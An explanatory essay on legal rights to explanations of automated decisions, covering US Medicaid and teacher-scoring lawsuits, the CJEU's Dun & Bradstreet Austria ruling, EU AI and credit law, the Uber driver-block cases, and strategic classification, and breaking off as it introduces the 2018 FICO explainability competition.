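Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed at home. When the state merged two programmes in January 2016, the federal Medicaid agency expected it to use an objective tool instead, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. There is a reasonable case for one, since two nurses may give the same person different hours. The state chose a method called Resource Utilization Groups. An assessor asked standard questions, and software used the answers to place each person in a group expected to need similar amounts of care, which determined how many hours the person received.

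Idaho's formula changed the budget by a specific amount for each answer that counted. When a system sorts people into groups instead, an answer matters only if it moves the person into a different group, and then it can matter a great deal. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes how a single scoring point, such as one for a fever in the last three days or open pressure sores, could make a huge difference to a person's hours for the whole year. An explanation would have to name the person's group, the answers that put them in it, and any different answer that would have put them in another.

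The recipients who sued alleged that the new method had cut their hours by 43% on average. Their lawyers discovered several kinds of error:

- The vendor's software did not properly account for diabetes or cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people, as The Markup (2020) reports.
- An assessor recorded that a man with two amputations had no mobility problem, because he could get around in a wheelchair.
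- The system reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, give this example. The answer was literally true, but the system treated it as a sign that he needed less help.

A list of the answers that counted, and the group they led to, would have given all these people something to challenge. Someone with cerebral palsy could have seen that their condition was missing. Calo and Citron report that state officials admitted under questioning in a 2016 federal case that they did not know how the system worked. Its designers and the software vendors were "unable, or unwilling" to explain it either. Officials and their partners had missed the errors that the recipients' lawyers found, and often lacked the expertise to find them.

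The courts stopped the system for a different reason, inadequate public notice. Seven recipients, including Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, sued in state court in January 2017, arguing that the department had not properly told the public what it was adopting. The court temporarily barred the department from cutting the plaintiffs' hours, and the state's supreme court upheld that order. In May 2018 the trial court found that the department's notice had not described the nature and significance of the change, and barred it from using the method for anyone in the state until it had adopted the rule properly.

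That left the state free to try again. It issued an emergency rule, for which the trial court held it in contempt. It also adopted a new rule while its appeal against the ban was pending, and the trial court lifted the ban. The Supreme Court of Arkansas therefore dismissed the appeal as moot in April 2019 (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*), and a week later it reversed the contempt finding. The new rule used written Task and Hour Standards, which allow time for tasks such as bathing, so a recipient could at least see which task had lost time. But the plaintiffs had won because of how the state made the original rule, and the Arkansas rulings gave no one a right to have their own hours explained.

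### Houston's teachers

The school district in Houston, Texas, used a model to judge teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved, and relied on low scores to dismiss some of them. A private company, SAS, owned the model and kept its equations and source code secret even from the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' expert testified without contradiction that nobody could check a score without that material. The district did not verify the scores itself. It also told teachers that correcting one person's score would require rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be very expensive and would change everyone else's scores.

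A federal judge refused to dismiss the teachers' due-process claim. The company's right to keep its trade secrets did not necessarily allow the district to fire people on the basis of them. The judge wrote that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", a passage Eppink later quoted to the Senate committee. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to fire teachers based on scores they could not verify.

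Houston's model was more complicated than Idaho's spreadsheet, and its scores depended on one another. With full access, an expert might have been able to reproduce a teacher's score, but the case did not establish whether anyone could then have explained that score to the teacher.

The Idaho case is more informative because the formula there was only a sum. The officials truthfully said that they could not explain it, but someone with both years' formulas, both sets of answers and some time could have explained K.S.'s cut. When an organisation says its system is too complex to explain, it is worth asking who has the formula, whether anyone kept the previous version, and which staff can run it. If nobody has the formulas or can run them, the organisation doesn't yet know whether complexity is the obstacle.

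An organisation with good answers to all three questions might still be unable to explain a neural network's decision. Being able to trace a sum in Excel doesn't mean someone can trace a result through millions of weights. Eppink concludes more cautiously that if a basic spreadsheet can go this wrong, complex systems need closer control. The cases also can't show how common such failures are, since people have less reason to sue agencies that explain their decisions well.

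### Idaho's search for a replacement

The settlement that the court approved in January 2017 required Idaho to build a new budget tool. Until it does, participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011. The department chose a new assessment, the SIS-A, after consulting a group that included the plaintiffs' own lawyers. In 2021 those lawyers asked to see its manual. The publisher, a professional association that sold the manual on its website for $130, refused to let participants have it. In August 2023 the court ruled that basing budgets on the assessment while hiding the manual "defies logic" (quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, 2025). The publisher stopped working with the state, which lost its new tool as a result. Nobody had asked before choosing the SIS-A whether participants could see the manual, and a contract could have settled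 that question.

By then Idaho had missed a court deadline of June 2022. It argued that compliance had been impossible, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) rejects that defence. A party that pleads impossibility must show "categorically and in detail" why it could not comply, and difficulty or expense is not enough. The state had blamed a condition of federal pandemic funding that would have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side. But its contractor had said it could provide the staff, and the state had neither sought money to pay for them nor asked the court for more time.

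The judge held the department in contempt, although it was a close call. The department had made serious efforts, and its choice of the SIS-A was reasonable because no one had foreseen the dispute over the manual. The ruling concerns a failure to obey a court order rather than a refusal to explain a decision, but its test would be useful when an agency calls an explanation impossible. The agency would have to identify the obstacle and show what it did to overcome it.

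The judge ordered the department to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring the settlement. In January 2026, fourteen years after K.W. and the other plaintiffs first sued, the department was "back to square one" in its search for a budget model, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

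## A refused phone contract in Austria: complexity and trade secrets in court

The Idaho participants could demand reasons because the US Constitution limits what a state may take away without fair procedures. European Union law also requires private companies to explain some automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on two of the reasons companies give for refusing to explain a decision, complexity and trade secrecy, in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract.

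*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns a customer identified as CK. According to the judgment, a mobile phone operator refused her a contract after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells credit assessments. National judges send the CJEU questions about EU law, then apply its answers to settle such disputes themselves.

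### What the company told her

CK complained to Austria's data-protection regulator, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B challenged the order. It had already told her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that anything more was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this information did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at its prediction, and that the company should at least have given adequate reasons for being unable to explain.

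That ruling became final, but D&B disclosed nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city replied that D&B had already done enough. She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to order specific acts and did not know which ones. It appointed an expert, who thought D&B had to disclose at least:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
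- the mathematical formula
- the value D&B had given CK on each factor
- the exact bands within which different data received the same value

This is roughly the table of points behind an American scorecard. The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information against a list of the scores D&B had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after her own score.

The Vienna court had good reason to want D&B's explanation checked. The information D&B had sent CK, including the score, showed that her credit was very good. Yet the operator had refused her a contract at €10 a month because the assessment it received indicated that she was not creditworthy enough. D&B's explanation could hardly have been a faithful account of that assessment.

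### When a score counts as a decision

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

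The words "an explanation of the decision" appear only in recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble. Lawyers argued for years about whether that created a right to an explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), one side objected that a recital is not binding, and Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that the GDPR's rights together required explanation in practice.

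Credit agencies could also avoid explaining a refusal because they calculate the score but another company refuses the contract. Blasek (2025) describes the position of a customer refused by a German bank. The bank says it made no automated decision of its own, and the agency refers the customer to general information in its privacy notice.

The CJEU closed that gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that an agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score and its client "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to enter into a contract. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, points out that the ruling left open when a score stops having a decisive influence, and how anyone could prove it. Austrian courts later had to deal with that problem.

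### What the company has to explain

The CJEU put CK's case on hold until it had decided SCHUFA, then gave judgment on 27 February 2025. It held that Article 15(1)(h) confers a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person asking. The court reasoned that people can't effectively use their right to contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the information has to be good enough for that purpose.

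D&B therefore had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If D&B had told her about an equally weighted score but sent the operator a different one, it had to explain how it obtained the score it sent and why the two differed.

The judges also ruled that a company can't comply just by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula and the bands on the expert's list would let a statistician check D&B's answer, but they would not by themselves explain anything to CK.

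The CJEU held that complex operations do not relieve the controller, the organisation responsible for the data, of its duty to explain. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says it is "often not possible" to find out why an AI system made a decision. The two statements are compatible, because the court did not find that every system can be explained. Under the ruling, an organisation bears the consequences if its system can't be explained, which is a strong reason to check this before buying one.

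They also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed for the GDPR in 2017. A company can produce one by changing a value and running the model again, even if the model is too complex for anyone to follow its calculation. The company must still have the data and the version of the model it used, and the rerun does not show why the model responds as it does.

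The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify that the explanation was true. The CJEU answered a narrower question, saying that another part of Article 15 lets her check whether her personal data are correct. It gave her no direct way to check that D&B had used the rule it described. Unless a court or regulator demands the material and checks it, she has to rely on the company's description.

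### Two answers to the same customer

Suppose an agency uses a scorecard with four factors, and the phone operator accepts customers who score at least 200 points. (D&B's real figures are not public, so these are invented.) The following answer would not meet the judgment:

> We calculate scores by a recognised statistical method, using data such as your age, address and payment record. We give these data equal weight. Further details are a trade secret.

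All of it could be true, but the agency could send it to any customer. Attaching the formula would make the letter longer without making it any clearer. This answer should do better:

> On 3 March we gave the phone company a score of 175 for you. It accepts customers who score 200 or more. You received 45 points for your age, 30 for your district, 20 for having lived at your address for eight months, and 80 for having no unpaid debts. People who have lived at their address for three years or more receive 50 points instead of 20. With those 30 extra points, you would have scored 205 and passed. If any of these details are wrong, or you want a member of staff to review the result, you can write to the address below.

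A customer who has actually lived there for five years could now get the decision reversed. Even if she has not, she might still object to the agency's use of her district. The letter reveals only a few values from the table of points. If the agency considered even those secret, it could ask a court or the regulator for permission to leave them out while keeping the sentence about the address.

The agency can write that sentence only if the operator has told it the pass mark. Under the SCHUFA ruling the score itself can be the decision, so an agency might comply by explaining the score alone. The customer would then not learn whether any change would have got her the phone. To address this, the operator and the agency can agree in their contract who tells customers the pass mark.

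### Who decides what is secret

Information is a trade secret under EU law if it is not generally known in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Idaho's hidden spreadsheet would probably have failed the second condition, since the health department had no competitors.

Austrian law had gone much further in favour of companies by denying people access to their data, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law precludes such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a national legislature can't fix the result in advance. A company that claims secrecy must now give the allegedly secret information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's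 personal data, such as the comparison scores the Vienna expert wanted. Weighing the interests should not end in a refusal to provide any information at all.

Companies fear that competitors will copy their methods. That may be a good reason to keep some of the material from the customer, but it is a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator, whose staff have a legal duty of secrecy. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, observes that consumers are still not directly entitled to learn how an agency weighs their data. They depend on the authority's decision, and the CJEU did not indicate whether weights or formulas should normally stay secret.

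National traditions differ on how far trade secrets can limit an explanation. Blasek notes that in 2014, under Germany's previous data-protection law, the Federal Court of Justice treated the score formula, the weights and the choice of comparison groups as trade secrets that outweighed the customer's interest in transparency. In 2025 a German trial court took the opposite view under the GDPR and required an agency to explain how much weight each input had.

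### What happened in Austria afterwards

CK's case went back to the Vienna Administrative Court, and no later ruling appears to have been published. The CJEU gave judgment more than five years after an Austrian court first decided that D&B owed her an explanation.

The regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), moved faster. On 11 March 2025 it wrote to the trade association for credit agencies that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that an answer had to address the individual case. Agencies that claimed secrecy would have to show the material to the regulator, which could fine those that failed to answer or cooperate.

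In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to another person's complaint from December 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) reports that the agency had sent a three-page reply and denied making any automated decisions. It emerged in the proceedings that the agency had given other companies scores for the complainant in 2016 and 2018, which indicated "very good creditworthiness". The agency claimed trade secrecy without specifying which information was secret, and it did not hand over the material despite the court's repeated requests. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain properly.

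A court can easily reject a secrecy claim that the agency refuses to substantiate, so the case gives little indication of how a court would treat a well-documented claim to protect, for example, one factor's exact weight.

Austria's highest administrative court has since narrowed the group of people who can ask for an explanation. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. The lower court had found that the company could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments if their scores were too low, but had not found that it refused this man anything. The agency's lawyers asked whether it was enough that their client might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision. The judges said no, as they had in December 2025. The right covers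 only scores behind a concrete decision that significantly affected the person.

This fits the wording of the GDPR, which ties the right to automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22. But it means that someone who wants to check a score before applying for a contract can't use this right to have it explained. A shopper who never sees the option to pay by invoice may not know that a decision took place, and the shop, not the agency, has the evidence. CK didn't have this difficulty because the operator had told her why it refused.

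Few people will litigate for years over a phone contract. Franke (2025) proposes treating explanations as a public good and creating an institution as an intermediary between consumers and scoring companies. Such an institution could examine a scoring system once for everyone, so that each customer wouldn't have to find an expert.

### Newer rights, and when they apply

Two newer EU laws also give people a right to an explanation, and neither requires the decision to be fully automated.

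| Right | Decisions covered | Who must explain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) with Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including scores on which a client draws strongly | The organisation that made the decision or score | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | The lender | 20 November 2026 |
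| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system | The deployer | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but open to dispute |

The new Consumer Credit Directive, which works through national legislation, lets a borrower ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that automated processing only has to be "involved", so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each result. The lender also knows its own pass mark, which a credit agency may not.

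Article 18(3) of the directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A refused borrower who learns that age, sex or address lowered the score could argue that the lender broke this rule. CK could not have used the directive, though, because a service that the customer pays for monthly is not normally a credit agreement.

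The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats systems for certain sensitive uses as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and access to public benefits. Under Article 86, people who believe that a decision based on such a system harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring. It should matter more to a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who has read a system's ranking, because the GDPR right may not cover a decision that a person really made.

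It is unclear whether that applicant can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force a few days earlier, postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 (Cooley, 2026). According to *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies.

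A deployer could reply that Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is postponed, so no system is legally high-risk before December 2027 and Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The literal reading seems slightly better, because Article 86 refers to the list of uses in Annex III, which already exists. But an applicant would be unwise to rely on that reading alone until a court has ruled.

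SRD Rechtsanwälte explain that systems already in use before the new date generally must meet the high-risk obligations only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If courts extend this exemption to Article 86, a deployer could keep using an old system without ever having to give this explanation.

The GDPR right could change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate package that would simplify Article 22. It was still a proposal in January 2026 (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). The Datenschutzbehörde's *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) predicted at least two to three years of negotiation, which would mean no new text before the end of 2027. Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, did not change Article 22.

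### Whether explanation methods can meet the legal standard

A company with a scorecard can use its table of points to describe the procedure it actually applied, but a company with a black-box model has to rely on a post-hoc explanation. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, fiduciary duties and product liability. They found that each area needs explanations with different properties and that existing methods do not fully provide them. The main weaknesses were faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches the model, and estimates of how confident anyone can be in an explanation. This is a serious problem under the CJEU's test, because a company that can't tell how faithful an explanation is doesn't know whether it is describing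 the principles it actually applied.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the AI Act's demands into technical properties, such as faithfulness and robustness, and ranks explanation methods by their potential to comply. A developer can use the ranking to choose a method, but even the top-ranked method may not satisfy a court. Legal experts reviewed sample outputs for *The explanation dialogues*, and the researchers could not conclude from their responses that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts judged each explanation largely by whether it would help people exercise their rights.

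A more radical objection is that the law asks for a contradiction, since an explanation has to be both concise and true to a complicated model. *The Limits of AI Explainability* expresses this as a bound. Let κ(δ) be the length of the shortest explanation of a model whose error is at most δ. A rule that demands an explanation shorter than k with an error of at most δ is impossible to satisfy if

k < κ(δ)

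The inequality is sound, but the CJEU set no figure for either k or δ. The bound also covers the model's behaviour on every input, while CK asked only about her own input. An explanation such as "With three years at your address you would have passed" is short, and the company can confirm it exactly by rerunning the model. The objection would be stronger if a court required a complete and precise account of a large neural network in plain language.

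Górski makes a different complaint, that technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction" because they let companies satisfy the transparency rules on paper while the consumer learns nothing useful. In earlier studies by Górski and colleagues, lawyers saw texts in which methods such as LIME and SHAP had highlighted the influential passages, and were unsure how to interpret them. Average weights can also mislead. For example, income may carry half the weight in a model overall, while credit history decides a particular refusal.

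Górski thinks lenders should instead justify their decisions by setting out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, and explaining how these lead to the result. Nobody expects a judge to describe the brain activity behind a ruling. A judge who relies on an expert can't give the expert's opinion as the only reason, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on an outside score should meet the same standard.

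The criticism of raw weights and formulas is convincing, and the CJEU shares it. But lawyers' difficulty with highlighted text is weak evidence of how a customer would understand "20 points for eight months at your address". The comparison with judges is also flawed, because a judge's written reasons have to support the ruling on their own, and a higher court can overturn it if they don't. A lender can refuse credit for almost any lawful reason, so it could write a persuasive letter about the applicant's income when the score had depended on the district they live in, and the applicant would then contest the wrong point.

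The same risk affects Górski's suggestion that language models could draft these justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods. Górski acknowledges that such models can invent facts and proposes constraining them with logical rules written by experts. Those rules would have to ensure that the letter cites only the factors that actually produced the score, and for a black-box model the lender would still need a reliable way to identify those factors.

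## Drivers blocked by Uber: would an explanation help cheats?

Credit agencies that keep their formulas secret mainly fear competitors, but the taxi app Uber also argued that explaining why it had blocked a driver would show dishonest drivers how to evade its fraud checks. Drivers from Britain and Portugal challenged this argument in the Dutch courts, which heard the case because Uber runs its European business from Amsterdam. In 2026 the Dutch data-protection regulator fined Uber almost €825 million over automatic blocks in an overlapping period.

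### How drivers lost their accounts

Uber looked for fraud with software that applied dozens of rules, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary on the case by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati. Uber said two members of its risk team then examined each alert, along with other facts, and decided whether to close the driver's account. In the alerts described by UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), Uber's systems linked one driver to irregular trips and another to software that manipulated the driver app.

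Other alerts depended on a guess about what the driver intended. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report from August 2026, gives the examples of unnecessary detours to inflate the fare and trips that drivers accepted without meaning to complete. Software can't observe either intention. It can record that a trip was five kilometres longer than usual, but the driver may have been padding the fare, avoiding a closed road or taking the passenger to a cash machine.

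Four drivers sued over their closed accounts. Uber told all four that they had committed fraud and that its decision was final, but it told only one what the alleged fraud was. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that in a related case, six drivers asked for more information and received a PDF with a general description of the personal data involved. Uber warned in one email that it might notify the police, and the appeal court noted that an allegation of fraud could affect a driver's taxi licence.

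### The Amsterdam rulings of April 2023

The drivers had mixed results at first. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain the logic of one fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. But the same court accepted that Uber's staff, rather than its software, had decided to close the drivers' accounts.

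The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about Uber on 4 April 2023, in one of three linked rulings on the two companies. It found no evidence that the staff review had been "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, which brought the cases, the reviewers worked in Kraków and Uber had not made their qualifications clear. The court held that software alone had in effect decided three of the four cases. The fourth driver, whom Uber had told about the suspected behaviour, lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account.

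Uber argued that information about its fraud checks was a trade secret, and that disclosing it would let drivers circumvent the checks and competitors copy them. The court held that the GDPR exception Uber relied on limits a person's right to a copy of their data, not the right to information about automated decisions. It also found that Uber had not shown that refusing all information was necessary and proportionate. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023), whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, adds that the court weighed the companies' secrecy against the harm that unexplained dismissals do to workers.

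So the court decided that the risk of helping cheats could not justify complete silence, but left open whether an explanation would help them. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, goes further in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), reporting that companies can't use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to an explanation. The legal scholar Metikoš (2023) reads the rulings more narrowly in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The rulings' reasoning supports that reading, because the companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of how their systems worked.

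Drivers were still entitled to know the factors behind a decision and their respective weights "at an aggregate level", in enough detail to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber also had to explain how it used personal data to set pay and allocate trips. Ola had to give information about the "fraud probability scores" it used in allocating work.

The court did accept one of the companies' main arguments, that this right covers only fully automated decisions. A company can therefore avoid the duty by having a competent person review each case, even if that person relies heavily on the software. Metikoš criticises this result because people need an explanation in those cases too. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses the problem for app-based workers by covering decisions that software merely supports. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to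 write it into national law.

### What Uber disclosed afterwards

Six months after the appeal ruling, two of the three successful drivers still had no proper explanation. In *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the drivers' union ADCU says Uber sent more information about the staff review that the court had dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the factors or logic of the automated part. Uber again argued that the decisions had not been automated and that it needed to protect its security and trade secrets.

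On 5 October 2023 the district court rejected these arguments and held that Uber owed the two drivers €584,000, which was 146 days of penalties at €4,000 a day. The judge refused to cap the total. She wrote, as a suspicion rather than a finding, that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving "an insight into its business and revenue model", a motive unrelated to fraud.

Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the same court found Uber's explanation to the third driver sufficient, so Uber could adequately explain at least one accusation of fraud. The other two accusations may have depended on more sensitive signals, but Uber would have had to show that case by case.

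### The regulator's fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights association, made a separate complaint to the French data-protection regulator on behalf of Uber drivers, eventually 171 of them. The regulator passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). On 17 August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022.

The AP found that Uber had made fully automated decisions with serious effects on drivers and had not told drivers enough about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, identifies these decisions as temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings.

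Uber denies that it ever automated permanent blocks, and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate, saying that few drivers were affected and that 126 in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and leaves out drivers whom Uber blocked temporarily. The AP says that Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet made a final decision.

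The AP fined Uber for letting software decide alone and for giving drivers too little information. It did not rule on whether anyone could explain the decisions. Even its finding about information rests on Article 13 of the GDPR, which covers what a company tells everyone when it collects their data, not how it explains one person's block. A block for low ratings would not have been hard to explain, since Uber could have told the driver their average rating and the minimum it required.

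### When disclosure helps a cheat

Fraud detection differs from lending in that some of the people it assesses are trying to defeat it. If Uber reveals a reliable warning sign and fraudsters learn to avoid it, the company may have to use less reliable signs, which would flag more honest drivers. Secrecy can therefore protect honest drivers as well as Uber's profits.

How much damage disclosure does depends on what people can do with the information. Someone who knows that a feature counts against them can either fake a better value or improve in reality. Faking makes sense if

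cost of faking < benefit of passing, and cost of faking < cost of real improvement

Suppose Uber recognises a location-faking app by its file name. A driver who learns this can rename the file in a minute and continue to charge for journeys that never took place. The file name then no longer separates honest drivers from cheats, and Uber has gained nothing. But if Uber tells drivers that it blocks people who repeatedly accept trips and then abandon them, the obvious way to avoid a block is to complete more trips, which is what Uber wants. Likewise, telling borrowers that missed payments lower their score gives them a reason to pay on time, because a payment record is hard to fake.

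Many features are somewhere in between. A driver can raise a low rating by being polite. A driver can also fake a better rating by getting friends to book short trips and give five stars, but this costs money and leaves evidence.

Revealing a threshold can help cheats even when revealing the feature it applies to would not. Suppose Uber investigates any driver with more than eight suspicious detours in a month. Drivers who know that detours count have a reason to make fewer of them, but if they also know the limit, they can pad eight fares every month without being investigated.

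Computer scientists call the study of this kind of behaviour strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Moritz Hardt and colleagues modelled an organisation that announces its rule and people who then change their features whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. The organisation can allow for this in advance. Suppose passing is worth €300 to an applicant and each faked point costs €15. Anyone within 20 points of the pass mark will then fake the difference, so the organisation can raise the pass mark from 200 to 220 and still pass the people it wanted.

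That solution burdens honest applicants. Someone with a real score of 205 deserved to pass under the old mark, but must now spend €225 to fake 15 points or be refused. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) that this burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

It is better to choose features that are easier to improve than to fake. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this choice in 2019, using the example of a teacher who decides how much tests and homework count towards a mark. Students can raise their marks by studying or by cheating, and the weights affect which is more worthwhile. A company that commissions a fraud detector can ask whether each proposed feature is easier to improve or to fake before anyone trains a model.

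Secrecy can also make a system less accurate. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues studied people who have to guess a hidden rule from the decisions others received. They found that under some conditions the hidden rule makes more mistakes than a published one, because the designer expected people to respond to the actual rule and they respond to wrong guesses instead. All these results come from simplified models in which everyone acts rationally, so they can't show how many drivers would exploit a particular disclosure, but they do undermine the assumption that any disclosure must make a system worse.

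### Giving drivers the facts but not the thresholds

Uber could tell a blocked driver which trips it considers suspicious without revealing how many it tolerates. For example:

> We have blocked your account because we suspect deliberate detours. On 4 June at 18:10 you drove 14 km on a trip that usually takes 9 km. We have listed six similar trips below. If there was a reason for any of these routes, such as a closed road or a request from the passenger, please tell us before 20 June. Someone who can reopen your account will read your reply.

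A driver who padded those fares already knows about them and learns only that Uber noticed. An innocent driver may not know which trips caused the trouble, and can now look for a roadworks notice or a message from the passenger. These facts therefore help honest drivers much more than cheats. The aggregate weights that the Amsterdam court ordered Uber to disclose could help cheats more. Knowing that detours make up 40% of a fraud score could help a cheat decide what to avoid, but it wouldn't tell an innocent driver which trip to defend.

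What to tell drivers and what to withhold depends on the signal. Here is one reasonable division for the signals in the Uber cases.

| Signal | What the driver should learn | What Uber could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary detours | Dates, routes and distances of the suspicious trips | The number that triggers an alert |
| Accepting trips without completing them | The trips concerned and what happened on each | The number that triggers an alert |
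| Software that manipulates the app | The dates and the kind of manipulation | The technical trace that revealed it |
| Low customer ratings | The average, the minimum and the period covered | The names of the passengers |

Even partial disclosure can reveal something about how Uber decides whom to block. If a hundred blocked drivers compare their letters and the shortest list has nine trips, they know that nine can be enough. Uber could make that knowledge less useful by also checking a random sample of drivers with fewer detours. It may also need to say nothing for a few days while it secures evidence, but that reason no longer applies once the investigation is over, so it can't justify a permanent block without an explanation.

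When Uber accuses a driver of using manipulated software, the driver may need the detail that Uber has the best reason to hide. A driver accused of faking their location might suspect a faulty phone but can't prove it without the technical trace. An independent reviewer could examine the trace and the detection rule in confidence, and check whether the rule identified what Uber says it did. Companies in the EU already have to submit trade-secret claims to a regulator or court in a similar way, as Rijo notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026).

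A reviewer can test the software but doesn't know why a driver left the usual route on 4 June, so the driver still needs the facts. The review must also be quick, because a blocked driver loses income every day, whereas CK could wait years to learn why she had been refused a phone contract. The reviewer therefore needs a short deadline and the power to have the account reopened.

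## The 2018 FICO competition: does a readable model cost accuracy?

Organisations defend black-box models, which nobody can follow, by saying they predict better. If they are right, a bank that insists on a readable model will refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who won't. In 2018 the American company FICO ran a competition to find good explanations of black-box models, and one team's entry suggested that lenders did not need them.

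### A competition to explain black boxes

FICO, which produces the best-known American credit score, announced the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in April 2018 (FICO, 2018). Its partners included Berkeley, Oxford, MIT and the US Department of Defense. Entrants received about 10,000 anonymised records of home-equity credit, which lets homeowners borrow against the value of their home minus what they owe on the mortgage. Each record had 23 features from a credit bureau, such as the share of accounts never paid late, and showed whether the borrower had fallen at least 90 days behind within two years. About half had, so a coin toss would be right about half the time.

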